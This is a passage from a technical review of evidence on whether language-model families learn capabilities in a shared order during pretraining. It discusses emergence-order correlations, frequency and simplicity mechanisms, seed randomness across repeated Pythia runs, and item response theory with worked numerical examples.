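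A clearer test, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would apply both kinds of threshold only to tasks that both models eventually master. If agreement stayed high under both, the low figures would be an artefact of including tasks that the models cannot do. If it fell under both, much of the 0.81 would come from the models failing the same tasks, and the order in which they learn the rest would be less stable than it appears.

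### Changing the start of training

The families in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, so a correlation between them cannot show which differences matter. Cheng and colleagues trained four small models that differed only in the symbolic stage before ordinary pretraining. One skipped this stage, and the others began with logical derivations, matching brackets, or simple algorithms such as sorting. Before training on ordinary text, the researchers kept the main body of each network and replaced the parts tied to a particular vocabulary.

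Starting with logic made the model learn faster. It needed 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model with no symbolic stage to reach an average accuracy of 80% on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues. By the end of training, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. The effect on the order in which the tasks emerged was less clear.

| Starts compared | Correlation of orders | Tasks compared |
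|---|---|---|
| None and logic | 0.80 | 14 |
| None and brackets | 0.80 | 14 |
| None and algorithms | 0.77 | 10 |
| Brackets and algorithms | 0.77 | 11 |
| Brackets and logic | 0.56 | 15 |
| Algorithms and logic | 0.90 | 13 |

The model that began with logic learned faster than the ordinary model, but its order of skills matched the ordinary model's as well as any other did. A change early in training can therefore speed up learning without much changing the order in which skills appear. The sample is too small to tell whether the low value of 0.56 means that brackets and logic lead models to learn skills in different orders. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.83, which overlaps with the interval of 0.70 to 0.97 for the highest value.

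The number of tasks varies between pairs of models, which suggests that the researchers left out tasks that one of the two models never acquired. If so, shared failures did not inflate these correlations, which average 0.77. The small size of some tests is a bigger concern. One of the 17 tasks had a single question, and two had six true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses gets at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and with more than 60 checkpoints saved per run, a model is likely to pass such a test early by luck.

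Related experiments also give reason for caution about single runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that an early stage of symbolic training changed scores on a grammar benchmark by only a few points, less than the scores varied between checkpoints of the same run. In five or six of twelve combinations of model size and training data, the apparent effect was positive at some checkpoints and negative at others. These results concern scores rather than emergence orders, but researchers infer emergence orders from the same kind of fluctuating curves.

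### Other architectures and the earliest stages of training

Liu and colleagues tested only Transformers, the dominant design, in which a network can access every earlier token in its input. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, included two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, which compress earlier tokens into a running summary and update it with each new token.

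The researchers trained six copies of each of the three designs on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Corresponding copies trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers also included existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, some of which had trained on a different collection, the Pile. In total, they examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

The study recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to each of more than 110,000 words in natural sentences. It did not test whether the models could do tasks. It then measured how well three simple statistics explained these probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of its context.

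The "behavioural phases" of the title are changes in how much of the models' predictions each statistic explains. In the first phase, the predictions come to follow word frequency. In the second, word frequency becomes less influential and five-word sequences become more so. In the third, these influences change more slowly and begin to stabilize. All the models went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models usually entered each phase sooner than smaller ones, while the opposite was true of the two sizes of GPT-2.

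Models of all three designs made very similar predictions. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of the newly trained models gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across designs. This is less surprising because word frequencies vary enormously, so any two models that have learned which words are common will correlate highly. When frequency had its greatest influence, the three statistics together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

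Models go through these phases before they acquire most of the capabilities that benchmarks measure. The larger Pythia models began to pull ahead of the smaller ones on standard benchmarks only during the third phase. The Mamba and RWKV models had 130 and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, fewer than the number between two checkpoints in the study by Liu and colleagues. The Mamba and RWKV results show that models with different designs begin training in a similar way. It is still unknown whether a Mamba model would later acquire translation before arithmetic.

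Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, also studied early training in Pythia and OLMo-3. They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct word form, as in "I love books", than to an incorrect one, as in "I love book". In Pythia, the preference for correct forms began to grow by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. In OLMo-3, it levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens.

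The models' internal representations of words took longer to settle, until after 100 billion of 300 billion training tokens in Pythia and around 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion in OLMo-3. The researchers conclude that both families learn the forms of words before their meanings. This is weak evidence for a shared order of capabilities, because the measure of meaning records only how closely a word's representation resembles the one at the end of the same run, not whether the model understands anything. In both families, the representations settled about a third of the way through training, so the measure may depend more on the length of the run than on when the model learned what words mean.

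### How far the evidence reaches

Liu and colleagues compared models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their tests covered the first trillion tokens of training, about a sixth of OLMo-3's full training run. Skills that emerged after that point appear in their data only as failures, tied for last in the order of emergence.

The tasks were also simple. Most had answers of a word or less, and the instructions were in English even when the task involved French or Spanish. The hardest arithmetic took three steps. These choices made it possible to test models as small as 410 million parameters, but they leave out most of what people now use language models for, such as writing software or carrying out a long series of actions. Models that learn easy skills in the same order may still learn difficult ones in different orders, particularly if the difficult skills depend on specialized training data.

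The four families are not fully independent, because the Allen Institute for AI made two of them and all four trained on large amounts of English web text from overlapping sources. Results from Amber and Crystal show that training on a large share of code need not change the order much. Nobody has run the same test on a model trained mainly on text in a language other than English, or on text written by a stronger model.

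None of these studies followed the models into post-training. Developers who start from similar base models can choose to strengthen different skills first, and the pretraining results set no limit on how far their models can diverge. The companies with the most capable models do not publish their checkpoints, so outside researchers can compare only the finished models' scores.

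## What could fix the order: prerequisites, frequency, simplicity and chance

Liu and colleagues found a high average correlation between the orders in which four model families acquire capabilities. Whether a fifth family would follow a similar order depends on why these four agree. The usual argument is that developers train on similar text, give their networks the same objective of predicting the next token, and use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. On this argument, the text, objective and procedure determine what a network learns first, whatever its architecture and random starting parameters, so all families should acquire capabilities in the same order.

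Model families share an objective in pretraining, but not in post-training, where developers pursue different goals. Their training text is similar only to a degree, and they may use versions of gradient descent that behave differently. But the argument for a common order depends mostly on the claim that the objective, text and training method determine which capabilities come first. Three mechanisms could make that claim true: some skills depend on others, frequent skills get more practice, and networks tend to find simple solutions before complex ones. These mechanisms imply different results for families that differ in text or architecture, and none of them explains why two runs of the same recipe would ever learn capabilities in different orders.

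### Skills that depend on other skills

A model that cannot perform two operations should fail a task that combines them. *Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea measurable. It defines a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of examples, where training on some of the examples improves the model on the rest. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an even mixture of A and B needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone.

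One of their tests used short logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model is told in scrambled order that r is 1, y is the opposite of r, and b is the opposite of y, and has to find b. This means following the chain through three variables. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on either questions about the third variable only or an equal mixture of questions about the first, second and third. With the mixture, the model reached the same low loss on the third variable in 35.9% fewer steps, although only a third of its training questions were about that variable. The effect also appeared in ordinary language, where a model learning to write questions in Spanish ended with a 4.1% lower loss when three quarters of its training examples came from related tasks, such as writing questions in English.

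"Prerequisite" is a strong word for this relation, because the model that practised only the third variable learned it too, though more slowly. Practising one skill can also speed up learning another that does not logically depend on it. In three-digit addition, the last digit of the answer can be worked out without the middle one, yet a model learned the last digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the middle digit.

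How much order such links impose depends on how researchers divide the data. When Chen and colleagues sorted one collection of instructions by type, they found 97.4% of the possible links between skills. When they sorted legal texts by source, they found 3.9%. If every skill helps every other, or none helps any, the links give no reason to expect a particular sequence. Sorting a third collection by kind of task gave 42.7%, so the links there could favor some sequences over others.

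A strict dependency between skills is the best reason to expect a shared order, because it comes from the task, not the model. A family with unusual training text or an unusual design would still have to learn the component skills before the task that requires them. If an easier skill only helps with a harder task, the order is less certain, because a family with plenty of direct practice on the harder task might learn that task first. Dependencies don't determine the order of unrelated skills, such as closing a bracket and naming a capital city.

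### How often the text calls for a skill

Frequency can put unrelated skills in order. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some units are useful more often than others, so learning them reduces the loss more, and a well-trained network acquires them in order of usefulness. Finally, the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most common unit helps on a share of the text proportional to

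k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. If the number of training steps a unit needs is inversely proportional to its frequency, and the first unit takes T steps, then the n-th takes T × n^(α+1). The loss that remains after n units is proportional to n^−α. This would explain how the overall loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, since the smooth curve is a sum of many small jumps.

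A small example with invented figures shows how the choice of text affects the order. Suppose that a model acquires any skill after 60 million uses, and that five skills have frequencies in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, which is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 to keep the numbers round. One model family trains on text that is 90% prose and 10% code, and a second trains on equal amounts of each.

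| Skill | Uses per 1,000 tokens of prose | Uses per 1,000 tokens of code | Tokens needed with 10% code | Tokens needed with 50% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 60 | 60 | 1 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Forming a plural | 33 | 3 | 2 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Closing a bracket | 12 | 92 | 3 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Naming a capital city | 16.5 | 1.5 | 4 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Adding two numbers | 8 | 48 | 5 billion | 2.1 billion |

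For brackets, the first mixture contains 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 92 = 20 uses per thousand tokens, so reaching 60 million uses takes 3 billion tokens. The second mixture contains 52 uses per thousand, so the skill appears after 1.2 billion tokens. Copying comes first in both families, but in the second, brackets and addition move ahead of plurals, and addition also moves ahead of capital cities. Although the networks are the same, three of the ten pairs are inverted, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5.

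Smaller differences in training text mostly affect the order of rare skills. On a Zipf curve, the most common skill occurs twice as often as the next, whereas the thousandth occurs only 0.1% more often than the one after it. A slight change in the mixture can therefore swap neighbouring skills far down the list without changing the order at the top. Two model families could learn elementary skills in the same order but differ in which of two specialized skills they learn first.

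Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks were equally complex but differed in frequency, and networks learned them roughly from the most common to the rarest. The order was noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, and they suspect the random starting parameters had some influence.

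The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues used the internal responses of a small Pythia model to sort 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory implies, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The loss on most individual tokens also fell at several model sizes instead of dropping all at once, so either most tokens draw on many units or the units do not exist. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They also treat the units as independent, but suggest that a network of dependencies, which would combine frequency with prerequisites, might be more realistic.

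Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, suggests why skills might follow a power law. He treats the data as points on a grid and joins neighbouring points when the same rule can handle both. If the joins are sparse enough, the points form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a skill. With more joins, most of the data fall into one giant cluster, which is a single continuous problem that a model solves more and more precisely. Model families then have no sequence of separate skills to share.

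### Simple solutions first

Even if two skills are equally common, one may be easier for a network to represent. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why gradient descent often produces simple solutions first. In a landscape where each location is one setting of the parameters and the height is the loss, a saddle is a level place where the ground still falls away in some direction, like a mountain pass. The researchers prove that wherever training could come to rest in a small network, a larger network of the same design has a corresponding level place, which is usually a saddle.

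Training that starts from very small parameters can pass through a series of these saddles. At first the network behaves as if it had one working unit, and it approaches the best solution that one unit allows. The loss then hardly moves until a second unit begins to contribute. The loss drops, and the cycle repeats. A solution is "simple" here if it needs few units. A unit may be a neuron, a pattern detector in an image network, or an attention head, the part of a Transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use.

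In networks without nonlinear steps, the data determine what is learned first. Each component of the relation between input and output has a strength s, and the weights that represent it initially grow in proportion to e^(st), where t is training time. If two components have strengths of 1 and 0.5 and their weights both start at 0.001, the weaker component's weights will have reached only 0.03 when the stronger one's reach 1. Adding more units hardly changes the timing, so small and large networks should learn the components in the same order.

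Chance matters more in attention. In the simplified version that Zhang and colleagues study, a head with larger weights also grows faster, so a small initial lead becomes a large one. They illustrate this with a weight that grows at a rate equal to its square. If one weight starts at 0.0010 and another at 0.0009, the second has reached only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. Random starting values therefore influence which head learns and how long the loss stays flat. The mathematical analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, although simulations of several deeper ones showed similar stages. Networks that start with large random weights generally skip the stages.

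Two architectures can both learn simple things first and still learn in different orders, because what counts as simple depends on the available units. The order also depends on the version of gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealized form of Muon, a newer training method, on linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent learns components one at a time, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. Idealized Muon learns all the components at once, each in time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weaker ones first, the reverse of gradient descent's order. In most of the experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), networks learned simpler mappings faster, but an image network called ResNet did the opposite when trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

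The amount of data can also determine when a network gives up a simple rule for a better one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing a file, where the total size is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 per example. The better rule gives a smaller total after 2,250 examples. If the crude rule needs only 0.2 bits per example on another family's text, the switch comes after 9,000. Both families make the same switch, but a skill that the first family learns after it may come before it in the second.

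The effects of simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in natural text. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study training and not just finished models, cites evidence that networks of many sizes and designs learn simple statistics first. Language models, for example, learn early which token tends to follow which. The paper cautions that if simple patterns are also the common ones, networks may learn them first because they occur often.

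| Mechanism | If the text differs | If the architecture differs | Order of two unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Parts still come before the whole | The same, unless the network can solve the task another way | None implied |
| Frequency | The order follows the new frequencies | The same | More common skill first |
| Simplicity | The order changes if different patterns become prominent | The order may change | Simpler skill first |

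Liu and colleagues found a close match between Amber and the code-heavy Crystal. This is some evidence against frequency as the main cause, but it is not decisive because nobody counted how often each tested skill occurs in the two models' training data.

### Chance and the search for attention patterns

Two runs of one recipe share their text, objective, training procedure and architecture, but these do not completely fix the order in which single skills appear. Baherwani and colleagues studied repeated Pythia runs, in which the same skill arrived at different times or not at all. They had ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token became the model's top choice for a given prompt. One prompt contained a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit. At the two largest sizes, all ten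 runs eventually supplied the missing digit.

The change was usually sudden. In one of the largest models, the probability of the correct digit stayed near zero for most of training and then quickly jumped to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a less technical account of the research. An all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have caused this jump, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

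To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the checkpoints just before and just after the change, and recorded where each attention head in the later checkpoint directed its attention. They then imposed these patterns on the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, without altering its parameters, and identified the 16 heads with the largest effect on the correct answer. Replacing the patterns of all 16 together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could already carry out most of the computation, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens. For copying, it needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the text to copy. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

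These tests each used a single prompt, which probably exaggerates how much the timing of a whole capability varies. Within the copying task, different prompts became solvable at different times. The sets of important heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, against 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the prompts relied on partly shared mechanisms. A test with many prompts would average out some of the differences in timing.

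The researchers then built an artificial task for which they knew the right attention pattern. A small Transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned the output bits in sudden steps, and runs with different seeds learned them in different orders. One would expect this from the mechanisms above, because the outputs were equally common and equally complex, and none was a component of another, so only chance could determine their order.

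The task was harder when there were more possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct bits, the network learned almost at once. Learning therefore resembles a search, and *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares attention heads to lottery tickets. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding a pattern by a certain step, at least one of eight heads would find it 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 heads would find it 81% of the time. This would explain why larger models acquire skills earlier and more reliably. Adding heads did improve learning in the experiments, provided each head was large enough for the task.

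Other designs performed differently. A second artificial task used rows of coloured cells, in which a hidden rule set each cell's next colour based on its own colour and its neighbours'. The network had to work out from the earlier rows which of many rules applied.

| Network | Odd-or-even task | Coloured cells |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with one layer | Solved | Too shallow to solve it |
| Transformer with 8 or 12 layers | Not solved within 10,000 steps | Better than with fewer layers |
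| MLP-Mixer | Solved about ten times faster than by a Transformer | Worse than a Transformer |
| Mamba and RWKV | Worse than a Transformer | Worse than a Transformer |

MLP-Mixer combines positions through a fixed set of learned weights. This suits the odd-or-even task, where the relevant bits are always in the same places. It does not suit the coloured-cell task, where the network must learn the same local pattern separately at every position. Mamba and RWKV made little progress on the odd-or-even task, even with 16 bits.

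The results for depth are the hardest to reconcile with a universal order. A one-layer Transformer learns the odd-or-even task and fails on the cells, while a twelve-layer one does the reverse within the same number of steps. However, the networks were trained on each task separately, and language models differ far less in depth than these two networks. The experiment shows that architecture alone can reverse an order, but it does not measure how often this happens among real model families.

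### Scale changes the odds of learning a skill

If some runs of a given size acquire a skill and others never do, the skill doesn't emerge at a single size. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to do addition. The smallest networks all failed. As the researchers increased the depth, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. From then on, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, even though the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one network at each size would probably have seen a breakthrough, and might have seen it at a different size with another seed.

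Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They took a model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 random ways, and trained each version further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some versions scored near zero and others scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached this level with only 10% MMLU. More examples and a larger model both raised the probability of success, so the frequency of a skill in the training text may affect whether a run acquires it as well as when. However, these models were relearning a skill they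 had before the reset, and fresh pretraining runs might be more or less variable.

Some runs fail because they learn a different rule. In another experiment, networks turned statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. Among 80 runs with six layers and text that mostly favoured the correct rule, most applied it to new sentences almost perfectly, but some applied the crude rule and scored zero. Calling those runs late would be misleading, because they had settled on the crude rule.

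The Qwen2.5 versions had similar pretraining losses, distributed in a single smooth peak, even when their MMLU scores split into groups. Two models can therefore predict text equally well overall but differ in whether they have a particular skill.

One run is therefore a poor guide to the order in which its family acquires capabilities. Suppose that at a certain size 70% of runs acquire skill A and 40% acquire skill B, independently. Then 12% of runs will have B but not A. A researcher who trained only one of those runs would conclude that the family learns B first.

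### Stable averages across fifty runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten at each of the same five Pythia sizes, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. The runs differed in their starting parameters and in how the documents were shuffled. Baherwani and colleagues appear to have studied these very runs. Yet van der Wal and colleagues describe pretraining as largely stable. Runs of the same size had similar benchmark accuracy throughout, except for two of the 410-million-parameter runs, in which the loss spiked and performance fell.

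The groups measured different things, which explains much of the contradiction. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so luck on one question offsets luck on another. The individual answers were far less stable, and two runs with equal scores often got different questions right. From about step 10,000 onwards, agreement between runs was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means identical answers.

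The fifty runs also show roughly how random variation compares with the spacing of events in training. The researchers divided each run into phases using statistics of the parameters, such as their average size and variance. The table gives the mean step of each phase change, in thousands, with the standard deviation between runs. It leaves out the two failed runs.

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
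|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In the 160-million-parameter models, the changes are at least 16,000 steps apart and their timing varies by less than 2,000 steps, so it is highly predictable. In the largest models, the first two changes are about 17,000 steps apart but the timing of each varies by more than that, so the phases did not become more regular with size. These phases describe the models' parameters rather than any capability, so they cannot show whether skills are equally well separated.

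### When random timing leaves the order intact

Random delays can reverse the order in which two skills emerge only if the delays are large compared with the gap between the skills. A train that runs up to ten minutes late will never arrive after one due two hours later, but it will often arrive after one due five minutes later. A delay that affects all skills in a run equally does not change their order.

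Suppose each skill has a typical emergence point in a family, and each run multiplies that point by a random factor, drawn independently for each skill from a lognormal distribution. The table shows how often a run would acquire two skills in the opposite of their usual order if a one-standard-deviation change multiplies or divides the emergence point by 1.4 or by 2.

| Later skill usually needs | Reversed if the typical factor is 1.4 | Reversed if it is 2 |
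|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as many tokens | 32% | 41% |
| 2 times | 7% | 24% |
| 4 times | 0.2% | 8% |
| 10 times | almost never | 1% |

The same amount of noise can produce high or low correlations between runs, depending on how widely the tasks' typical emergence points are spread. If these points are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 billion and 1 trillion tokens, a random factor of 1.4 leaves a correlation of about 0.97 between two runs' log emergence points. If the typical points all lie within a factor of three of each other, the correlation falls to about 0.47. A broad set of tasks, from copying letters to multistep arithmetic, can therefore show a stable order even though the timing of each skill is partly random.

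The real amount of noise is uncertain. The 48 copies of GPT-2 in *Language acquisition* had an average correlation of 0.74, which in this simple model means that the random variation in timing was about 0.6 times as large as the variation between skills. This estimate comes from grammar and other language tests in small language models, and may not hold for anything else. The simple model also assumes that every run eventually acquires every skill. If some runs never do, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a skill can be missing from a run no matter how far apart the skills usually appear.

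Nobody has yet collected the data needed to separate chance from real differences between families. That would require several runs of each of several families, tested on the same tasks at closely spaced checkpoints. An easy first step would be to run Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks on the PolyPythias checkpoints, which are public. However, those models have at most 410 million parameters and would probably fail many of the harder tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten repeated runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but those checkpoints were not public when they wrote.

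Experiments that change one thing at a time could test these mechanisms. If frequency sets the order, a model that meets a skill twice as often should acquire it after about half as many tokens. Researchers can count how often a skill appears when developers publish their training text. Removing all practice of a component skill would show whether the composite skill arrives later or never. To use one task as a warning of another, researchers also need to know how much the timing of those two skills varies between runs. In the simple model above, fewer than 1% of runs will reverse the pair only if the usual gap between the skills is more than 3.3 times the standard deviation of each skill's timing, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

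## Item response theory and the assumption of one difficulty ranking

Few developers publish checkpoints, but researchers have recorded how thousands of finished models answered individual benchmark questions. They often analyse these records with item response theory (IRT), a group of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its standard form assumes that model families acquire capabilities in the same order, so it cannot test whether they do. The useful evidence comes from cases where the standard form fits the data badly, and from extensions that allow a question to be harder for one family than for another.

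### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the probability P that a language model answers a question correctly as

P = σ(θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(−1) is 27%, σ(0) is 50% and σ(2) is 88%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question therefore has an even chance of answering it.

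The two-parameter model adds a number a, the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

When a is 3, a model half a unit below the question's difficulty succeeds 18% of the time, and a model half a unit above it succeeds 82% of the time. When a is 0.5, the figures are 44% and 56%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the mean of the models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

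Questions seem to differ in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of up to 192 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Those benchmarks mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests, but there is no obvious reason for questions about mathematics or history to vary less.

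To fit either item response model, researchers find the abilities and question parameters that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The usual procedure doesn't use the content of the questions or information about who trained the AI models being tested.

### Why shared question parameters imply a shared order

Suppose a model has acquired a capability once its probability of success reaches a threshold t. Rearranging the two-parameter formula gives the ability it needs:

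θ = b + ln(t/(1 − t))/a.

The right-hand side depends on the question and the threshold but not on the model's family, so each question has one fixed place on the ability scale. As a model improves, it passes the questions in the order they appear on that scale, whichever company trained it and however fast it learns. The same holds for a task made of many questions, because the average of several rising curves also rises and crosses the threshold once. If all families share the question parameters, their emergence orders can differ only through measurement error. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes a similar assumption about whole benchmarks.

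The shared order can still depend on the threshold. For example, if item 1 has a = 1 and b = 0, and item 2 has a = 3 and b = 0.5, item 2 is more difficult but has a steeper curve.

| Threshold | Ability needed for item 1 | Ability needed for item 2 | Passed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | Item 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.64 | Item 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.96 | Item 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.23 | Item 2 |

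The two curves cross at an ability of 0.75, where a model has a 68% chance of answering either item correctly. Every family passes item 1 first if the threshold is below 68%, and item 2 first if it is above 68%.

This example lacks a stricter property that psychologists call invariant item ordering. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) defines it to mean that a question that is harder than another for one test-taker is harder for all of them. The Rasch model has this property because its curves all have the same slope and never cross. In the example, a model with an ability of 0.5 scores 62% on item 1 and 50% on item 2, while a model with an ability of 1 scores 73% and 82%. If these were finished models from two developers, their scores would look like evidence that capabilities emerge in different orders, even though the weaker model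 would also score higher on item 2 than on item 1 if its ability rose to 1.

Relative thresholds can turn such a crossing into an apparent inversion. Suppose emergence means reaching 80% of a model's own best score, and one model stops improving at an ability of 1 while another reaches 3. The weaker model passes item 1 at an ability of 0.34 and item 2 at 0.71. The stronger one passes item 2 at 0.96 and item 1 at 1.16. They acquire the items in opposite orders even though the question parameters are the same for both. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found much less agreement under relative thresholds, especially between models of unequal size.

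### When a question is harder for one family

The assumption of shared parameters fails if a question is harder for one model family than for another of equal overall ability. This is called differential item functioning. In the Rasch model, the question then has a separate difficulty for each family.

Suppose question X has a difficulty of 0 for every family, while question Y has a difficulty of 0.5 for family A and −0.3 for family B. At a threshold of 50%, family A passes X before Y, and family B passes Y before X. If Y's difficulty for family B were 0.2 instead, Y would still be easier for family B than for family A, but both families would pass X first. In this model, two families can acquire capabilities in opposite orders only if there is differential functioning, though differential functioning does not always reverse the order.

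Differential functioning is separate from a difference in overall score. If every question were 0.8 easier for family B, the fit would assign its models a higher ability. Researchers can detect differential functioning only by comparing questions with one another, and the result depends on which questions they use to match the models.

Exam designers often measure the size of the effect by multiplying the difference in log-odds between matched groups by 2.35. They consider a result large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 (*Finding Words Associated with DIF*, 2025). When a is 1, the 1.5 threshold corresponds to a difficulty shift of about 0.64, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 65%. Much larger shifts occur when the groups are languages instead of model families. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 32% of MMLU questions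 differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, and that the average difficulty shift on the benchmark was 1.5.

The correlations from pretraining give a rough idea of how large such effects might be for whole tasks. Suppose the tasks' shared difficulties follow a normal distribution, and each model adds its own random deviation to every task. The average correlation of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found would then imply deviations with a standard deviation a little under half that of the shared difficulties, or less if noise caused some of the disagreement. Models from the same family agreed barely more than models from different families, so most of the deviation seems specific to individual models or sizes, and very little to families.

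### The case against a single ranking

In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue that no single ranking exists. They used the recorded answers of 112 models to questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The two-parameter model normally requires each question's discrimination to be positive, since a negative value would mean that more capable models do worse on it. When Yao and colleagues dropped this requirement, many questions had a discrimination near or below zero.

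Yao and colleagues also found that the fitted model predicted that nearly all the language models would succeed or nearly all would fail on 42.5% of 3,000 questions, whereas the actual results were unanimous on only 2.7%. They argue that if there were a single difficulty order, a stronger model would correctly answer nearly all the questions that a weaker model does. On GSM8K and MathQA, many pairs of models broke this rule, with the stronger model missing many questions that the weaker one had solved.

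IRT predicts probabilities, so a stronger model missing questions that a weaker one solves does not disprove a single difficulty ranking. Suppose the weaker model solves each question with a probability of 70% and the stronger one with a probability of 80%, independently. The stronger model is better on every question, yet it misses 20% of those the weaker one solves. Two equally good models with a success rate of 80% would also each miss 20% of the questions the other solved.

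Differences in difficulty between questions reduce the share of the weaker model's solved questions that the stronger model misses, but do not remove it. If the weaker model scores 95% on an easy half of the questions and 45% on a hard half, and the stronger model scores 98% and 62%, their averages are still 70% and 80%. The stronger model now misses 14% of the questions the weaker one solves. This share approaches zero only if discrimination is so high that every model is certain to solve the questions below its ability and certain to fail the rest.

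A better test would compare the observed share with the share that the fitted probabilities predict, or with the share for two training runs of the same recipe. The share for two such runs is probably well above zero, since van der Wal and colleagues' repeated Pythia runs often solved different questions even when their scores were equal.

The figure of 42.5% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a question has zero discrimination and 70% of the models solve it, the fitted probability is 70% for every model. A 50% cutoff then predicts success for all 112 models, although about 34 fail. If the fitted probabilities were instead all close to 0% or 100%, something went wrong with the fit, because a standard maximum-likelihood fit makes the average probability for each question equal to the share of models that solved it. Neither possibility implies that the models learn things in different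 orders.

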